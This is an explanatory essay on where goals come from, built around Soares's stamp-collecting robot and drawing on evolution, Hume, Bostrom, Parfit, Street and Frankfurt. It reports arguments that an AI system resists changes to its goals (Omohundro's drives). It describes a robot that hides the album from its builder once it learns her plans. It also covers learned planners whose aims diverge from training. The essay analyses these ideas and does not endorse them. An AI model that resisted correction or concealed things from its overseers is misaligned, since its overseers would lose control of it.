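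These people's ancestors didn't aim to spread their genes either, so these people haven't abandoned an original goal. Nobody had a concept of genes until recently, and an animal rewarded only for having grandchildren would hardly ever get feedback in time to learn from it. The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues quote, prove a version of this. An agent that fully understood how the world works would do best if it wanted only descendants, but one without that understanding does better if it also values things like eating and sex.

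The reward that was best for the simulated bird in the corridors can go wrong elsewhere. In a large field with an endless supply of worms in one square, the bird would earn less for eating there repeatedly than for walking to places it hasn't been, because novelty has nearly seven times the weight of food. It would probably leave the worms and go hungry.

It is uncertain whether stamp collecting has a similar history. The reader who asked why Soares's robot wants stamps supposed that humans evolved a tendency to collect because it was useful. Storing food clearly helps squirrels and jays, and something like it may have helped people. There is also some evidence that human collecting has a biological basis. Steven Anderson, Hanna Damasio and Antonio Damasio (2005) studied 86 people with brain damage and found 13 who had begun to accumulate useless objects. All 13 had damage in the same part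 of the frontal lobes. A twin study by Iervolino and colleagues (2009) attributed about half of the variation in compulsive hoarding among women to genes.

This evidence is indirect, since it concerns people whose accumulating causes problems, not hobbyists, and a trait can run in families or depend on a certain brain region even if selection never favoured it. Collecting could be a by-product of other traits, such as a taste for novelty, a wish for status or enjoyment of completing patterns. So the reader's link between evolution and the builder's hobby is a reasonable guess, and the argument about what evolved rewards are like doesn't depend on it.

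### Does evolution tell us what training will do?

Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, use human evolution to illustrate a danger in training AI. Training searches for a system that scores well, but the system it finds may itself be a planner, which searches for actions that score well by its own standard. That standard can differ from the one used in training. In the same way, evolution selected for organisms with many descendants and produced people, who plan for things like pleasure, friendship and stamp collecting.

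Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the comparison. The "sharp left turn" is a feared moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly increase and the methods for keeping it aligned stop working. The essay is mostly about abilities, but it also argues that evolution influenced people's goals indirectly, by shaping a learning process that starts afresh in every newborn. Pope estimates that a brain updating twice a second goes through about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, whereas evolution makes one small adjustment between generations.

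| | A person | A robot trained by reward |
|---|---|---|
| What the outer process changes | Genes, which influence innate rewards and how the brain learns | The policy itself |
| Who does most of the learning | The individual, over a lifetime | The training process |
| What happens in a new environment | A new generation learns different behaviour from the start | The same trained policy meets unfamiliar situations |

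The last row matters most for goals. A modern person starts learning afresh, with old innate rewards and new experiences. Although people often describe contraception as a trained system's failure in a new setting, the people who use it today learned in that setting. In Pope's terms, ancestral and modern humans are two different training runs, so a difference in their behaviour doesn't show that a single trained system will change its aims when it leaves training. He thinks learning within one human life is a much better comparison for AI training.

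He adds that a developer could reproduce the human case only by making an inner learner whose rewards make no reference to what the developer wants, giving it billions of times more learning than the outer process, and then leaving it unsupervised. He compares this to a car company that fits landmines as hubcaps. Other car makers would learn nothing about their own cars if that company's cars exploded.

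Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, objected in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that Pope explains one development in human history and then concludes that nobody should cite evolution for anything about AI. By that standard, Mowshowitz argues, we would have to give up most arguments from comparable cases, because the mechanism is never quite the same. He also thinks that if the company with the landmines had built the world's most functional cars, this would be worth knowing. Pope replied in a comment on the *Response* that evolution isn't a human organisation, so its failures aren't evidence about how human organisations tend to fail. Pope meant the company to show that two cases can look alike and have completely different causes.

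Pope seems right about contraception and about what evolution shaped. But Hubinger and colleagues need evolution only as an example of a process that selects for one thing and produces planners who want another. The example shows that this can happen, but not how likely it is in AI training. The CoinRun experiment is better evidence of that likelihood than human history is, because in it a single trained policy encountered a new environment and ran past the coin.

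The contrast in the table could also weaken as AI systems change. In a discussion under *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, one reader expected that somebody will eventually get language models to keep improving on their own, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did by playing against itself. Another thought this would make progress gradual rather than sudden. They were discussing abilities, but continued learning would affect goals too. A system that kept learning for years after its developers had finished with it would be more like a person, with built-in rewards and behaviour that nobody had trained directly.

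Milder cases already exist. The robot that learned to follow its rewards from drawer to drawer adapted even though its parameters were frozen, so its training had produced a small learning process. Language-model agents that keep notes on what worked do something similar. Neither comes close to Pope's ratio of billions to one, and developers can inspect the notes.

In AI, the engineer's choice of what to train with resembles evolution more closely than training does. Suppose the builder had compared training set-ups with different reward functions. She would then have been running the search that Singh and colleagues describe, but judging the results by stamps instead of fitness. The best reward function by that measure might well have rewarded the robot for something other than stamps, such as visiting shops it hadn't been to lately.

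## Where explanations of a goal stop, and whether knowing its origin should change it

The builder might trace her fondness for stamps back through her childhood to the brains of her ancestors and still be unable to say why stamps are worth having. The Scottish philosopher David Hume noticed how soon people run out of reasons why something is worth having. In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man wants to keep his health, and he wants health because sickness is painful. If you then ask why he hates pain, he can't give a reason. Hume calls avoiding pain "an ultimate end".

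The man might also answer that he needs his health for his work, his work for money and money for pleasure. Hume thinks it would be absurd to ask why the man wants pleasure. He argues that one thing can't always be the reason for wanting another, so people must want something for its own sake.

This argument gives no reason to think that everyone's chain ends in the same place. Hume's examples stop at pleasure and pain, but in the next paragraph he counts virtue as an end too. A chain could also go round in a circle instead of ending, but a robot that wanted dice only to swap them for bottle caps, and bottle caps only to swap them for dice, would have no reason to make the first swap.

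Hume could still name a cause where he couldn't give a reason. A little later he traces people's tastes to "the internal frame and constitution of animals", and that constitution to God. A biologist today would cite natural selection instead of God, and could continue the explanation into chemistry and physics.

### Reasons and causes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes *motivating* reasons, which an agent takes to favour an action and acts on, from *normative* reasons, which favour or justify the action in the eyes of a well-informed, impartial observer. An earlier article, *Reasons for Action* (2009), describes Galahad, who hates Paraguayans and is sticking pins in their flag because an acquaintance has persuaded him that this is the most efficient way to destroy them. That is his motivating reason, though nothing justifies what he is doing. The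 acquaintance wanted to make Galahad's hatred harmless, which helps explain why Galahad is sticking pins in the flag but isn't a reason he acts on.

The builder's motives explain the robot's behaviour in much the same way.

| | Picking up dice | Collecting stamps |
|---|---|---|
| The reason the robot acts on | A trader swaps dice for stamps | None beyond the stamps |
| What would justify it | The trader really makes such swaps, and stamps are worth collecting | Philosophers disagree |
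| What caused it | The planner predicted that dice would lead to more stamps | A programmer wrote the goal in, because the builder liked stamps, because she grew up among collectors, and so on |

The robot's reasons for acting end with its intrinsic goal. That goal has causes, but they don't give the planner a further goal to pursue.

### Whether a final goal can be a mistake

On Hume's view, reason discovers facts and means but is "no motive to action" by itself. We can still criticise a want that rests on a false belief, as when the builder wants a certain stamp because she wrongly thinks it belonged to her grandmother. We can also point out that her hobby keeps her from something she wants more. But if she wants stamps for their own sake and accepts what she gives up for them, Hume would find no error left to correct.

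In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) similarly separates goals from reasoning. His *orthogonality thesis* is that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He argues that a search for good plans can serve any goal. For example, a programmer could replace the function that counts stamps in Soares's robot with one that counts grains of sand, and the rest of the program would predict and plan as well as before.

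Bostrom allows a few exceptions to his orthogonality thesis. A very simple agent might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an agent that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only about which combinations of goals and abilities are possible. Training might produce some of them far more often than others, and a trained network may have no separate goal function for a programmer to replace.

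Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume being right. Even if some beliefs, such as beliefs about what is morally right, can motivate an agent without any desire, a strong enough desire for stamps could still override them, or a highly intelligent agent might never form them.

The opposing view is that a final goal can itself be irrational. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which Bostrom quotes, Derek Parfit describes a man who cares in the normal way about his future pleasures and pains, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He minds pain as much as anyone when Tuesday comes, but in advance he prefers great suffering on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thinks this is irrational. The man needn't have any false beliefs and may be an excellent planner, so the fault must lie in the preference itself.

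A follower of Hume can instead object that the man's preferences work against each other over time. On Monday he would pay €10 to exchange a mild headache on Wednesday for an agonising one on Tuesday. On Tuesday he would pay another €10 to change back, leaving him with the original headache and €20 less. But if he sees this coming, he can make Monday's exchange irrevocable, and then nothing he wants on Monday counts against it. Anyone who still thinks he is making a mistake has to agree with Parfit that some preferences are bad in themselves. Many people do think he is making a mistake, and that judgement is most of the evidence for Parfit's view.

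Bostrom takes no side on whether the man is irrational, because the man is intelligent either way. So even if Parfit is right about rationality, that wouldn't change what a clever machine with strange goals would do.

Christine Korsgaard (2008; first published 1997) argues in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* that Hume's followers must give up even the rule that people should take the means to their ends. Suppose the builder says she wants a rare stamp, knows which shop has it and stays on the sofa. She seems to be failing by her own standards. But if her end is whatever she wants most at the moment, then her end is to stay on the sofa, and she has taken the means to it. Nobody could break the rule, and a rule that nobody can break doesn't require anything. For her to have failed, she must have some reason to pursue the stamp besides the strength of her desire. Korsgaard concludes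 that we can be required to take the means to our ends only if there are also principles that direct us to certain ends.

One can accept much of this and still doubt the rule rather than add further rules about ends. *Against All Reason?* gives a reason for doubt, because it examines several versions of the rule, including Korsgaard's, and finds none that people could violate and could also reasonably be expected to follow. Doubting the rule would make little difference to the stamp robot, which does what will get it stamps because its program works that way, not because it ought to. Even if Korsgaard is right that there are principles about ends, showing that they rule out collecting stamps would take another argument.

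### Whether a goal's origin discredits it

People sometimes feel that explaining a value explains it away, for instance when they hear that parents love their children because of natural selection. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, turned this feeling into a precise argument. Her target is *realism* about value, the view that some things are good, or some reasons hold, independently of anything people value or would value on reflection. The argument has five steps:

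1. Natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. Animals that were drawn to danger ran off cliffs, and those that cared for their young left more descendants. This influence was indirect, because selection acted on inherited tendencies, such as the pull a bird feels to feed its chicks, and people's considered judgements grew out of tendencies like these.
2. Realists have to say how this influence is related to the independent truth about value.
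3. If the two are unrelated, our values could be right only by luck. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. Reflection can't correct the course, because we can only test values against other values with the same history.
4. If they are related, the obvious explanation is that ancestors who recognised the truth about value did better. But there is a simpler explanation. Valuing one's children led people to look after them, which left more descendants whether or not children have any independent value.
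5. Realists must therefore accept either that most of our values are probably wrong or a poor scientific explanation. Street gives up realism instead.

The same argument wouldn't work against our belief in cliffs. Believing in cliffs was useful because people could fall off them, so we can't explain the belief without assuming that cliffs exist.

Street accepts that her evolutionary claims are partly speculative, and she thinks other causes could play the same role. The builder could apply a small version of the argument to her own upbringing. If she believes that stamps are worth collecting whatever anyone thinks, but knows that growing up in a family of coin collectors would have made her just as sure about coins, she has some reason to doubt her belief.

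She has no such reason to stop wanting stamps, because wanting them doesn't commit her to any claim about independent value that could be false. Street thinks value depends on what creatures value, however they came to value it. On her view, we can learn that natural selection made us hate breaking our bones and still be right to think that broken bones are bad.

Pain, the last link in Hume's chain, is a difficult case for Street because it seems bad whatever anyone's attitude to it. She points out that some patients, after certain drugs or operations, report the same sensation as before but no longer mind it. If this is still pain, it isn't clear that they have any reason to stop it. If it is no longer pain because they don't mind it, what makes pain bad depends partly on an attitude. Some realists accept this, and say they only meant that value is independent of beliefs and judgements,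 not of feelings such as minding a sensation. That seems a reasonable position on pain, but it is weaker than the realism Street attacks.

David Enoch gave one of the main replies in 2010. He assumes that survival is usually good. Selection would then have pushed people towards valuing good things even if their ancestors couldn't detect truths about value, so it would be no coincidence if our values were roughly right. Street objects that realists can't assume a truth about value when all their beliefs about value are in question. Realists can answer that we also can't show our eyesight is reliable without trusting some of what we see.

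Still, this defence is available to almost anyone. Street imagines humans evolving more like lions, with males who feel they ought to kill young that aren't their own. Such creatures could start from their own assumption about what is good and conclude that evolution had led them to the truth. Enoch's reply therefore shows that realism is consistent with evolution, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know whether our values are better than theirs.

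### Telling the robot why it was built

Suppose the builder tells Soares's robot that she finds stamps dull and built it to make money. The robot adds this to its world model. It can now predict that she will sell the album, so it may change its plans and perhaps hide the album from her. But its goal stays the same, because its utility function depends on the number of stamps, not on why anyone wrote the function.

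A robot designed to do whatever its builder intended would treat the same conversation as evidence about what its goal requires. If she said she had only ever wanted 170,000 stamps, it would stop at 170,000, while Soares's robot would carry on. The goal's origin matters here because the goal refers to the builder's intentions.

A language-model agent might also claim that stamps are valuable in themselves. If its training would have led it to say this whether or not it was true, its claim is no evidence that they are. This is a reason to disbelieve the claim, but the agent could accept that and still go on buying stamps.

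People often have preferences about where their wants come from. If the builder found out that a dealer had paid her father to interest her in stamps, she might stop wanting to collect them, because she minds being manipulated. Another collector might find it funny and keep collecting, and neither would necessarily be making a mistake.

### Why an agent protects its goal

If the robot keeps its goal after learning where that goal came from, somebody might try to replace it. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gives the example of an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. It would then work against everything it had wanted before. According to *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a chess robot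 would resist even the harmless addition of a goal to play checkers, because it would then play less chess.

An agent that loses a goal also loses its reason to protect it. Suppose the stamp robot expects to collect 100 stamps a year for ten years, but a software fault will erase its goal tonight unless it gives a technician five stamps. It gives up the five stamps because it expects a net gain of 995 if it does and none if it doesn't.

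Suppose the technician fails, and in the morning the robot gives every outcome a utility of 0. Repairing the goal and leaving it alone then have the same utility, so the robot has no reason to accept even a free repair. If the fault had instead left it wanting dust, it would have a reason to refuse, because a robot that collects stamps has less time for dust. But the day before, the robot had a good reason to tell the technician to repair its goal whatever the robot said in the morning.

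Omohundro recognises some exceptions. An agent might save memory by deleting a part of its utility function that it never expects to use. It might also deter attacks by giving itself a desire for revenge and letting others see it. Bostrom adds that an agent may have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming more compassionate. In each case, the change serves the agent's current goals.

People seem less protective of their goals. Someone who isn't particularly fond of children may decide to have one, expecting to love the child for its own sake later. Bostrom suggests that we often let our goals drift because we don't know exactly what they are.

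Omohundro intends his conclusion to apply to advanced systems "of any design". That seems too broad, because one of the planners in Everitt and colleagues' grid world didn't try to protect its reward function. A policy that doesn't plan at all may have no reason to protect a goal either, though training could still give it a habit of resisting changes.

### Waking up without the goal

The reader who replied to Soares imagined the robot waking up one day without caring about stamps and asking why it ever had. But if the robot's program counted only stamps and then lost that function, it would rank every action equally and have no reason to ask. It would do whatever its program does in a tie, such as taking the first action on the list. To wonder about its past, the robot would still have to want something, even if only an explanation.

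The builder's story could satisfy that curiosity by explaining why the robot used to want stamps, but it wouldn't give the robot a reason to want them now. If the robot also wanted to please its builder, it would have a reason to collect stamps again as a way to please her, or to let her restore the old program.

A robot that stops collecting stamps may still want them. It might wrongly predict that the shops have none, or overestimate the effort of going out. One could test this by putting a stamp and a bottle cap equally close to it. If it takes the stamp every time, it probably still wants stamps.

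Depression raises a similar question about people, because loss of interest is one of its main symptoms. In a 2018 review of apathy and loss of pleasure, Masud Husain and Jonathan Roiser divide motivated behaviour into stages, including thinking of options, anticipating a reward, weighing it against the effort and enjoying the result. A fault at any of these stages could look like not caring. In a 2012 experiment by Michael Treadway and colleagues, people with depression were less willing than others to choose a harder task for a larger reward. Yet studies have often found that people with depression rate sweet tastes about as highly as other people do. A depressed collector might therefore still like a stamp that somebody hands her but not expect enough from it to go to the shop, though in other cases the enjoyment is lost too.

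Unlike a robot with only one goal, a depressed person who has lost interest in something usually has other reasons to want that interest back. She may be suffering, or want to be better company for her children. Behavioural activation, a treatment for depression, relies on such reasons, because patients plan activities and do them before they feel like it. In a trial with 440 adults in England, David Richards and colleagues (2016) found that it worked about as well as cognitive behavioural therapy. So a person can sometimes regain a desire by acting before she feels it, if she has another reason to start.

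She may also wish she still cared about stamps. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called a desire to have a desire *second-order*. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), he gives the example of a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving to understand them, but has no wish to take the drug. The collector, unlike the doctor, wants her old desire back so that it will get her off the sofa. Frankfurt calls wanting a desire to move you to act a second-order *volition*, and he thinks a being without any isn't a person. Soares's robot has no second-order volitions, no matter how well it protects its goal.

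Frankfurt later argued that caring about something is more than wanting it. Someone who cares about stamps would also mind if the desire faded, and would try to keep it alive. Omohundro's agents also try to keep their goals, but possibly for a different reason. The stamp robot protects its goal as a means to stamps, so it would give the goal up if that led to more stamps in its inventory. A collector might not want to become indifferent to her album even if a friend promised to complete it for her.

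In *On the Usefulness of Final Ends* (1992), Frankfurt added that it is useful to have some final goals, because without any we would have nothing worthwhile to do. A collector who had lost interest in stamps would therefore have a reason to find something to care about, whether stamps or something else, although she couldn't start caring just by deciding to. This reason wouldn't apply to a robot that doesn't mind being idle.
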